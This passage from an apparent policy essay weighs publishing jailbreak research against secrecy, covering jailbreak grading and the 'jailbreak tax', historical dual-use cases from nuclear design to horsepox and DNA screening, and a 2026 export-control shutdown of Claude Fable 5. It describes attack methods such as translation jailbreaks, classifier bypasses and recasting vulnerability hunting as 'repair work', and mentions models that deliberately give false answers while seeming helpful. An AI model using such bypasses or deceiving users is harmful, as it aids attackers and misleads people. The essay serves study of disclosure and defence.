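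A model can also produce something new, such as an exploit for an unpatched software flaw. Even if the prompt is easy to rebuild, others may not have the exploit soon, because they might never examine the same program. Fixing the AI model would not remove the flaw, which is in other software, so coordinated disclosure has to include the company that makes that software.

### Why a successful jailbreak can give a useless answer

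A high attack success rate may mean only that the model did not refuse. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and had reportedly succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time. The answers they got were mostly empty or incoherent. The original paper had shown the opening of an answer that looked like bomb-making instructions, but the full answers Souly's team obtained contained nothing useful for making a bomb.

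"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" proposed a stricter score, called StrongREJECT. A refusal scores zero. For any other answer, a grading model rates how specific and how convincing it is, and the score is the average of the two ratings after each is converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 answers, a simple search for refusal phrases overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, and StrongREJECT by 0.01.

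The choice of grader can greatly change how strong an attack appears. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested another translation attack on three small open-weight models. The attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% under StrongREJECT's criteria. Of 50 answers reviewed from one of the models, 31 only translated the request back into English.

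An attack can also make the model less capable. Nikolić and colleagues call this loss the jailbreak tax and define it as

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly but only 60% when jailbroken, the jailbreak tax, or the share of accuracy lost, is 25%. The calculation includes only questions the jailbroken model answers, so refusals do not affect it.

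"The Jailbreak Tax" tested eight kinds of jailbreak on models that had been trained or instructed to refuse ordinary mathematics and biology questions. The correct answers were known, so the study could measure lost accuracy exactly without having to judge dangerous answers. Some attacks barely reduced accuracy, while one reduced it by 92% on mathematics. An attack's success rate did not clearly predict how much accuracy would fall. In a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, some attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, yet accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

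This jailbreak tax has since become much smaller for the best models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost only 7.7%. Accuracy generally fell more on questions that required more reasoning than on those that required recall.

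Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement when they compared small and large versions of Llama 3.1. The choice of attacks may explain part of the difference. Some of the attacks Nikolić and colleagues tested used another AI model to rewrite the prompt, which can lose or distort part of the question, and a more capable model cannot recover what is missing. The attacks that Zhu and colleagues used left the question intact or encoded it in a way that a capable model could decode. For each attack, Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking and counted the best result, as a determined attacker might.

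UK AISI's automated attack did especially little damage to accuracy, reducing Opus 4.6's by only 2%. It also got at least 92% of a set of harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's classifier on each of three protected models. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a model's answers worse. However, their main tests used multiple-choice questions, which do not show whether a jailbroken model can write a long procedure without mistakes. In a preliminary test of longer agentic tasks, performance fell by 40% on average.

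Long procedures are also the hardest answers to check. Wu and colleagues built a system that splits an answer into steps, searches the web for evidence on each, and checks their order. They applied it to answers that four existing collections had labelled as successful jailbreaks. It rejected 51% of the sampled answers from one collection, 35% from another, 22% from a third and none from the fourth. Nobody independently confirmed that the rejected answers were wrong, so these figures measure only how often the system disagreed with the labels.

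The same researchers collected 154 answers in which models deliberately gave false information while appearing to help. Five other grading methods classified between 57% and 96% of these as successful jailbreaks, and the new system classified 42% that way. An attacker relying on similar software could easily trust such an answer.

Hiding confirmed answers is more useful when a jailbreak often produces errors, because attackers who rebuild the prompt may not get a reliable answer. This benefit shrinks as models lose less accuracy under attack and their raw answers become more reliable. Even then, an answer from a carefully made attack may be better than any a reader can get with a crude copy of the attack.

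### The toxic molecules

Drug researchers faced a similar choice in 2022. The Swiss government's Spiez Laboratory had invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, to speak about misuse of its technology at a conference. The company's AI software proposes new molecules and normally avoids those it predicts will be toxic. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues set it to favour toxicity instead.

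The drug-discovery program proposed 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold in less than six hours, according to the published commentary reproduced in Ekins's slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. They included known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic. The program ran on a 2015 Mac, WRAL TechWire reports.

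Urbina and colleagues published the general idea, the running time, the number of molecules and a chart of their predicted toxicity. They withheld the new molecules and details of the method, although the journal's reviewers could see those details. Spiez Laboratory approved the text before submission. The researchers had already removed some information when the editor and reviewers asked them to remove more. Ekins notes in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* that they removed this information even though the data and software were widely available.

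The researchers acknowledged that others could repeat the work. They wrote that they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. A specialist with similar software could probably produce another list overnight, so withholding this one would barely delay them. A later fix wouldn't help either, because nobody can withdraw open-source software and public data.

Withholding the list did keep it from people who could not or would not repeat the work. Some of them emailed to ask for the molecules, which Ekins says the company would never share. Their motives are unknown, and many may have been curious or had a legitimate interest. But their requests show that some people still want the results after the method is published.

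It is less clear how dangerous the list would have been. Nobody made or tested any of the molecules for the project. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the software, not that the proposed molecules were toxic. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, the security scholar Margaret Kosal says that turning such a list into weapons would still take advanced chemistry, engineering and suitable materials. This is difficult even for known chemicals, and harder for new, unstudied ones. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) objected that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents without AI inventing more.

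A reader with a list of 40,000 untested predictions would still have to do most of the work of making and testing the molecules. If the company had made ten of the molecules and confirmed that they were lethal, those ten names could have been more dangerous than the whole untested list. Ekins says the team stopped once the software had rediscovered a known nerve agent and closely related compounds, which they took as validation.

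Publishing that rediscovery supported the researchers' warning without revealing a new weapon, but it also gave readers expert confirmation that the method could find real weapons. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Filippa Lentzos, one of the researchers, said the work could be "a useful springboard for policy development", but policymakers didn't need the new molecules for that. In later slides, Ekins credited the publication with drawing more attention to misuse, but also asked whether the work should have been published at all.

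### Biological and chemical safety tests

AI companies test whether their models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. These tests need questions close to the real danger and reliable answers to grade against. The answer key can be more hazardous than anything a jailbroken model writes, because experts have already confirmed that its answers are correct.

Some tests reduce this risk by asking about related skills. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test is more directly related to weapons, since biosecurity experts selected its pathogens for their potential use in them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports results on 107 text-only questions from the virology test and all 100 from the pathogen test. Experts in the relevant fields wrote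 and checked the questions for both.

A company can publish a score on such a test without printing any answers, but readers need some idea of what the score means. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for these tests, written in consultation with 23 experts. The standard asks companies for an example question and answer, and for an account of how they wrote the grading criteria. If experts graded the answers, the company should also describe who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed. When some of this is too sensitive to publish, the paper recommends that the company give it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

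Company reports that predate the standard fall well short of it. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that none included an example question. Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether it tested knowledge of isolated facts or reasoning and planning. Reed and colleagues argue that a company can usually redact an example and still give readers the information they need.

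Comparing a model with human experts also shows how capable it is without revealing its answers. Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the other three. On one test, however, the experts had taken a harder version.

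### What a sanitised example can prove

A sanitised example either moves the request to a harmless subject or removes the dangerous details from a real answer. A prompt on a harmless subject can show what the attack looks like, as the baker poem did for adversarial poetry. But models don't refuse to discuss baking, so the poem cannot show that the method gets past a safeguard.

A redacted answer is better evidence that the model complied than that its answer was correct. Barton-Cooper published the headings and approximate lengths of several dangerous answers, all of which an automated grader had given the top StrongREJECT score. Readers can tell that the model wrote something long and organised, but not whether it was correct, because a deliberately false answer could have similar headings and perhaps a similar score.

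Researchers can provide stronger evidence without publishing anything dangerous. They can show that the attack gets past the safeguards by publishing complete answers to forbidden questions of the kind Souly and colleagues collected. They can also test whether the model still reasons well under attack by measuring the jailbreak tax on harmless questions with known answers.

Neither test can show that the model will give correct and dangerous help that is hard to find elsewhere. Specialists have to establish that by reading the real answers and comparing them with what is already available. They can then publish an overall judgement, such as how many answers were accurate and went beyond public sources, without revealing which ones.

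## When have limits on dangerous knowledge worked in other fields?

Governments, scientists and companies that tried to contain dangerous knowledge have usually delayed its spread but seldom kept it secret for good. Leaks did the least harm when attackers still needed something else, such as plutonium or years of laboratory training. Someone with a jailbreak prompt may need only a chatbot account, so the lessons of these cases apply only partly to jailbreaks.

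### Nuclear weapons

In 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began testing whether a country could design an atomic bomb from public sources alone. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country that might build one. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that has published the declassified records, the laboratory gave the job to two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, and a third joined later. They could use the open literature and the laboratory's computers, but no classified information.

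The physicists had a design by the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work. Livermore's professional weapons designers judged that it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb, though nobody built it to test that judgement. The physicists had chosen a more difficult type of bomb, partly because it was more interesting, and could have finished much sooner with an easier one.

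Secrecy about the design therefore delayed people this capable by three years at most. They were among the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and James Frank, the weapons designer who presented the results, doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists at Los Alamos did not.

The materials were a much bigger obstacle. The experiment's imaginary country would have needed a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, plus several hundred staff and about $10 million a year to run them. If such a country needed six years to build the plants and three to design the bomb, and did both at once, publishing the design would not get it a first bomb any sooner. The design would matter far more to a group that had stolen the plutonium.

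The American government still keeps most of the experiment secret. Officials could say from the beginning that the physicists had succeeded using only public sources, but the details were classified. Reviewers have even blacked out the bibliography of published works, presumably because it would save a reader the search. During the experiment, the physicists could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that they couldn't tell from someone's expression whether they were on the right track. Published success rates can similarly show someone rebuilding a jailbreak whether they are on the right track.

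The design of the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, was a better-kept secret, but one persistent outsider still worked it out. For years, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology challenged graduate students to design a hydrogen bomb, and none managed it. Then in 1979 an American magazine, *The Progressive*, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland explaining how the bomb works. Morland had taken only a few science courses at university and had no security clearance, but he pieced the explanation together in six months from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants.

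The U.S. government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin accepted that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", since it takes a large, sophisticated industry and many experts. But the judge barred publication because the article might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and get the bomb sooner. The judge reasoned that a court could later correct a mistaken ban, but nobody could undo a nuclear war.

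The judge also noted that only five countries had hydrogen bombs 26 years after the first American one, and inferred that the information was not easy to get. This is weak evidence, because the cost of the necessary industry could explain the small number just as well.

The ban lasted about six months, and the lawsuit helped to end it. Scientists at a government laboratory complained that officials' statements to the court had in effect confirmed Morland's explanation, which readers could not otherwise have known to be right. Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, then described a hydrogen bomb design in a letter, and a Wisconsin newspaper printed it. *The Harvard Crimson* reported that the government dropped its case the next day. *The Progressive* published the article in November. There is no public evidence that the article helped any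 country build a hydrogen bomb, although a government that had used it would be unlikely to say so.

### The bird flu papers

During the *Progressive* case, the Federation of American Scientists warned the court that genetic engineering might one day raise the same conflict. It did in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people.

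The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel, to review both papers before publication. In December 2011 the board advised the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that could help someone misuse the work. Certain authorised researchers would still have received the full details, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. The board had no legal power over the journals, Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. Both journals still held off publishing, CIDRAP News reported in *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012).

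The papers were delayed only a few months. In March 2012 the board reversed its advice after reading revised versions. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further scientific revision. Both appeared by that summer.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the board's reasons. Most members now thought that the altered viruses were not both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not enable misuse in the near future. They also thought that knowing the mutations might help health officials recognise dangerous strains, and that other countries might cooperate less on flu if the United States held back useful results. The six dissenters had the same evidence but concluded that Fouchier's paper would enable misuse immediately. They added that flu monitoring systems were too slow to make much use of the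 paper.

Both groups agreed that the country badly needed a way to give sensitive findings to people with a legitimate need for them. Without one, redacting the papers would have kept the details from many health officials who might have used them.

Independent discovery also weakened the case for secrecy. Fouchier said the two teams had found some of the same mutations, which came as "a shock" to both leaders. However, both ran well-funded specialist laboratories, so the overlap is weak evidence of how soon a terrorist group could have done the same. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports Fouchier's argument that terrorists would not bother, because they had easier and probably more effective methods. In the terms used for jailbreaks, he was saying that the capability gain was small. This is reasonable for most attacks, but few of the easier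 methods could start a pandemic.

The dispute led the United States to intervene earlier in the research process. Epstein describes how flu researchers voluntarily stopped this kind of experiment for about a year, after which new rules required government agencies to review such work before funding it. Avoiding a dangerous result is easier than hiding one that colleagues have already heard about at a conference. Prevention is less suited to jailbreak research, whose purpose is to find existing weaknesses before attackers do.

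### Horsepox and practical skill

David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta built the horsepox virus from pieces of DNA ordered by post. Horsepox does not make people ill, but it is a close relative of smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century before the world eradicated it. Evans described the experiment at a World Health Organization meeting in November 2016, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018). Two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018. By then the public had known of the result for months, so even if every journal had rejected the paper, that could have protected only the details of the method.

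In *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, Inglesby (2018) argued that the horsepox paper should not have been published. Only two laboratories officially hold smallpox, and anyone who could make that virus from scratch would get around the restriction. A synthetic biologist who advises the World Health Organization on smallpox said the paper contained steps that even an expert would not have known how to do. Inglesby also doubted the benefits. The researchers wanted horsepox for a possible vaccine, but an American government agency said it would have shared its natural sample.

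Noyce and Evans (2018) replied in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that talented scientists could already work out the method from earlier papers. They added that other people still could not carry it out, because published methods leave out details that experts know, and the work takes advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have.

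This reply overlooks Shevlane and Dafoe's middle group, who could follow the paper but not devise the method. DiEuliis and Gronvall similarly wrote that the publication might help only experienced people, a sentence they later corrected in *Erratum for DiEuliis and Gronvall* (2018). In *Synthetic viruses* (2018), Thiel saw no major change in the likelihood of smallpox returning, but Thiel had been the paper's academic editor, so this was partly a defense of the decision to publish it.

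This practical skill is often called tacit knowledge, and people learn it by doing the work and watching colleagues. James Frank made the same argument about nuclear weapons, saying that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts but that real understanding was much harder to pass on. He was responding to the belief, held by many people after the Second World War, that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper.

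The main objection is that this barrier is falling while the published papers remain available. Noyce and Evans themselves report that making genes became about 250 times cheaper in ten years, and that laboratories can now buy kits for some of the work. More people are also gaining experience. In *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, Koblentz (2020) noted that hardly anyone reacted when Tonix Pharmaceuticals, which funded the horsepox research, announced in January 2020 that it had made vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Even laboratories that do such work for good reasons train people who could later misuse what they learned.

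Assembling a virus takes skill as well as DNA, so the work may get easier more slowly than DNA gets cheaper. But an AI model that can explain why an experiment failed could replace some of the help a beginner would otherwise need from a colleague. A jailbreak that unlocks this advice could therefore make old publications more dangerous.

### How Lewis and colleagues weigh disclosure

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) advises scientists to consider who would use a finding and what those people lack, because few biological findings are purely safe or purely dangerous. It compares a dangerous project to a puzzle. Revealing one piece matters less when many others are still missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most dangerous to reveal. That piece may be a laboratory technique rather than a scientific result. Information is also more dangerous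 if it can replace something else the attacker lacks, such as money or skill.

Whether to withhold a discovery also depends on how many attackers there are and how skilled they are. If the attackers are few and highly skilled, sharing an easy discovery is fairly safe, because they probably know it already and defenders may benefit. But even an easy discovery may be worth withholding when there are many unskilled attackers, since most of them would never make it themselves. The same reasoning favours withholding an easy jailbreak only while skilled jailbreakers keep theirs private.

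Lewis and colleagues also describe a case in which secrecy backfired. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise. They published their papers without its genetic sequence because no treatment was available, so few other groups could work on a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their tests contradicted the original findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins, and showed that the danger was smaller than it first appeared.

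Warnings can also backfire. Lewis and colleagues cite a report that al-Qaeda began its biological weapons program because American officials seemed so worried about bioterrorism. This is an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because al-Qaeda didn't need technical details to be drawn to the idea.

### Access for approved researchers

Recent work on DNA screening shows how a finding can reach the people who need it without reaching everyone. Many companies make DNA to order and check each order for dangerous genes. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues call this manufacturing step a key choke point because it turns a computer design into physical material.

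In 2023, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and the biochemist David Baker used AI to write altered genetic codes for a known toxin. Nearly all the codes passed screening by four DNA companies, according to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. At a workshop that October, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised the researchers not to distribute their paper.

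*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, describes both a weakness in screening software and the update that now detects most of the altered sequences. The researchers worked on the repair with screening companies before publishing. They tested more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and the repaired systems still missed a small fraction, as WBHM reported in *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

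Anyone can read the paper, but the most sensitive data and code are under tiered access, with stricter conditions for more hazardous material. A non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds the data and code. Applicants must identify themselves and explain why they want access, and reviewers decide whether to grant it. The NSABB had no such arrangement 13 years earlier.

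Improving the screening probably protects more than restricting the data does. A skilled person with similar AI tools could generate new variants without requesting the data, but would then have to get them past the improved screening. However, companies' screening doesn't check DNA that people print themselves, and Noyce and Evans noted in 2018 that people could already buy machines to do this.

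Researchers can also limit the danger by demonstrating only part of a vulnerability. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises anyone who finds a gap in DNA screening to take as few steps as possible towards a real biological hazard. Someone testing a jailbreak could follow the same rule by stopping once it is clear that the model won't refuse, before it generates a complete procedure.

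In 2026, researchers proposed grading biological data by hazard, keeping most of it open and requiring approval for access to the most dangerous. Such a system could do a lot to limit access to unpublished data, but little once thousands of people have downloaded the files.

### GPT-2

AI companies have tried gradual release as well. In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2 in a paper but released only its smallest version, which had 124 million parameters. It withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce spam and false news. OpenAI released two intermediate versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

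The model was not hard to recreate. The two Brown University master's students mentioned earlier released one of the same size in August, six months after the announcement. They used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and found most of what they needed to know in OpenAI's paper.

Outside researchers used the nine months before GPT-2's full release to study how people might misuse the model and how to detect its writing. In November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. No obvious wave of misuse followed the full release either, so the lack of evidence does not show that the delay prevented misuse. GPT-2 was probably too weak to do the harm that OpenAI feared, though this was harder to know in February than in November. The delay gave OpenAI time to learn about the risk but probably prevented little harm directly.

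### The conditions for success

| Case | Withheld, and from whom | How long the limit lasted | What an attacker would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb design | Design details, from anyone without clearance | Three physicists produced their own design in about three years | Plutonium, costly plants and several hundred staff |
| *The Progressive* | The workings of the hydrogen bomb, from the public | About six months after the court's order | Advanced industry and many experts |
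| Bird flu papers | Methods and mutations, from all but authorised researchers | A few months | A specialist laboratory and training |
| Horsepox | Nothing in the end, though two journals rejected the paper | No lasting limit | Smallpox DNA, facilities and rare skills |
| DNA screening | Sensitive data and code, from anyone without approval | Still in force | A way past the repaired screening, and laboratory skill |
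| GPT-2 | The largest model, from the public | Six months until a replication, nine until full release | A computer able to run it |

A secret lasts longer when few people know it and it is hard to rediscover. The hydrogen bomb met both conditions for more than 20 years, while GPT-2 met them for a few months. Very few people know a new jailbreak at first, but the effort needed to find another varies enormously. UK AISI's attack on Anthropic's classifiers took months of research, so it resembles a weapons secret more than the withheld poems do.

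A physical or skill bottleneck limits the damage even after a secret is out. It also makes the value of secrecy hard to judge. Few countries have built hydrogen bombs, but that may be more because of the price of the factories than the classification of the design. Whether a jailbreak faces such a bottleneck depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who gets instructions for a biological weapon still has to carry them out in a laboratory, whereas a jailbroken model that acts as an agent can carry out parts of a cyberattack itself. If secrecy about a hacking jailbreak fails, there is therefore less left to limit the damage, although the worst biological attack would do far more harm than the worst cyberattack.

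Finally, someone has to be able to control access. Governments could prosecute people who leaked weapon designs, but the NSABB could only give advice, and OpenAI had no say over what the students released. The developer of a hosted chatbot has control similar to that of the DNA companies, but nobody has such control over an open-weight model.

### How one dissenter can end a secret

Even people who all want to prevent harm may fail to keep a secret, because it takes only one of them to publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose that publishing something would do more harm than good, but that each person who knows it has a probability p of wrongly concluding the opposite. If N people judge independently, the chance that at least one will publish is

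P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In one of their examples, p is about 16%. With four people, the chance of publication is about 50%, and with ten it is more than 80%. The decision falls to whoever has the most favourable view of publishing, even though nobody in the example is careless or selfish.

Bostrom and colleagues cite the *Progressive* case, in which the governments that knew how a hydrogen bomb worked all kept it secret until a magazine decided to publish it. In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asked whether the synthesis of horsepox virus was another case of one party acting while others held back. Journals can have the same problem. Inglesby noted that several may reject a dangerous paper, but only one has to publish it. The two journals that rejected the horsepox paper may have had reasons other than its danger.

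The formula exaggerates the problem when people rely on the same evidence, because they then tend to make the same mistakes. The opposite problem arises when one person can block something useful. If only one researcher knows of a jailbreak and wrongly decides not to tell the developer, a flaw that most others would have reported can stay open.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position discuss the decision with the others who could publish. If they cannot, they should imagine that everyone else has decided against publishing, and ask whether they would still trust their own judgement. In one version of the model, a person who is the only possible publisher should publish whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. With four possible publishers, each should publish only if the estimate exceeds zero by at least one standard deviation of its error.

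The GPT-2 episode shows the limits of such restraint. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, had also tried to replicate the model and planned to release the result, but decided not to after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. The students at Brown released their replication two months later.

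## What is lost when outsiders cannot see the evidence?

If researchers withhold a jailbreak's prompts and outputs, outsiders can't check how serious it is, and defenders can't test their systems against it. In June 2026 the US government restricted a leading AI model over a jailbreak report that very few people had read. Officials and the model's developer gave conflicting accounts of the danger, and the public could not check either account.

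### The shutdown of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations because it finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 came with stronger safeguards to keep those abilities from the general public.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way past some of the safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

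On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls that required Anthropic to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had described the jailbreak only verbally, although Anthropic had read a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

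The controls lasted 18 days. On June 26 the government let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new safety classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique.

### What the Amazon report showed

Anthropic had privately given the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who created Microsoft's and the Pentagon's first programs for paying outsiders to find flaws. Moussouris explained in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to look for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris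 concluded that defenders need this kind of help and that the safeguards had not failed.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could write that code too, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

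The administration considered the bypass serious. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said it had defeated the barrier between Fable 5 and Mythos's hacking abilities. He also said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026).

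Nobody disputes the dates, or that Anthropic kept Fable 5 running until the order arrived. Anthropic also accepts that the technique produced something its safeguards normally blocked, but the two sides disagree about most of the rest.

| Question | Anthropic and Moussouris | The administration |
|---|---|---|
| What did the bypass unlock? | Routine defensive work that weaker models can also do | The use of a cyber weapon |
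| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Officials called at 1 p.m. and allowed 90 minutes, without explaining the threat | Officials had spent hours that morning asking Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| Could Anthropic fix it? | Moussouris thought any fix would make the model worse for defenders | Sacks thought Anthropic could resolve it easily |

Even people on the same side described the evidence differently. Moussouris described scripts that test fixes, while Anthropic described code that demonstrates an exploit. Both descriptions may fit the same program, since one way to test a fix is to try the attack again. But someone who read only the first description would probably think the finding much less dangerous than someone who read only the second.

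Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that Amazon's demonstration involved no capability gain. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique could have done, because Amazon's researchers used flaws that weaker models could also find. If the technique got past a safeguard on this easy task, it may also do so on harder ones.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz proposed a test in *The Once and Future Fable*. Testers would choose real, unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos had found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. One group would attack it using Fable 5 and Amazon's technique, without knowing where the flaw was, while other groups used the two weaker models. If the Fable group did no better, the technique had given them nothing extra. Mowshowitz expected that result, but if the administration was right, the test would have been just as useful to it.

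Officials may have had evidence that they did not share. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members had already requested the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability.

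The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Albergotti cites a source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos (*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak. If either concern was decisive, publishing Amazon's evidence would not have ended the controls, but it would have shown that the jailbreak alone could not justify them.

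Publishing the full report would have done little harm if Anthropic was right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, but it could have been dangerous once Fable 5 came back online if Sacks was right. Without seeing the withheld material, outsiders therefore could not judge whether the secrecy was justified.

### Who checks the claim?

One remedy is to let a trusted reviewer read the withheld material and publish a judgement. Moussouris did this, and the public learned far more from her account than from the government or Amazon. Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business, wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon's testers had helped improve Fable 5's safeguards, but she did not describe what they had found.

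However, Anthropic had chosen Moussouris, which gave the administration a reason to doubt her. She said the company was not paying her (*The Atlantic*, quoted in Willison, 2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that an unnamed source told Axios the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". Her politics have no bearing on whether other models can find the same flaws, but a reader who can't see the evidence has to rely on the reviewer's reputation.

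More reviewers would help if they had all read the report. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had. But Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said he had also reviewed the research and had found "some valid findings but no unique capabilities", according to TechSpot (2026). Stamos also organised an open letter against the controls, which about 100 security professionals signed. Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the report. The signatories could judge from their own work whether other models find software flaws, so their signatures are useful evidence on that point, but they add little to what Moussouris and Stamos said about Amazon's findings.

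Both sides would find it harder to dismiss a reviewer they had agreed on before the dispute. CNAS proposes a permanent process in which two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency, would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, and decide what the public could safely learn. Such a process might have quickly established in June whether Amazon's technique gave attackers anything new.

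A published verdict from CAISI would not satisfy everyone, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement of the old safeguards is hard to reconcile with the shutdown, and a one-line summary from the company under review does not explain the discrepancy. A published verdict needs to include the tests the reviewer ran and the models used for comparison.

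### Testing a defence without the attack

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Outsiders can't check that figure without Amazon's prompts. They also can't test whether close variants of the technique still work, which matters more to anyone relying on the classifier.

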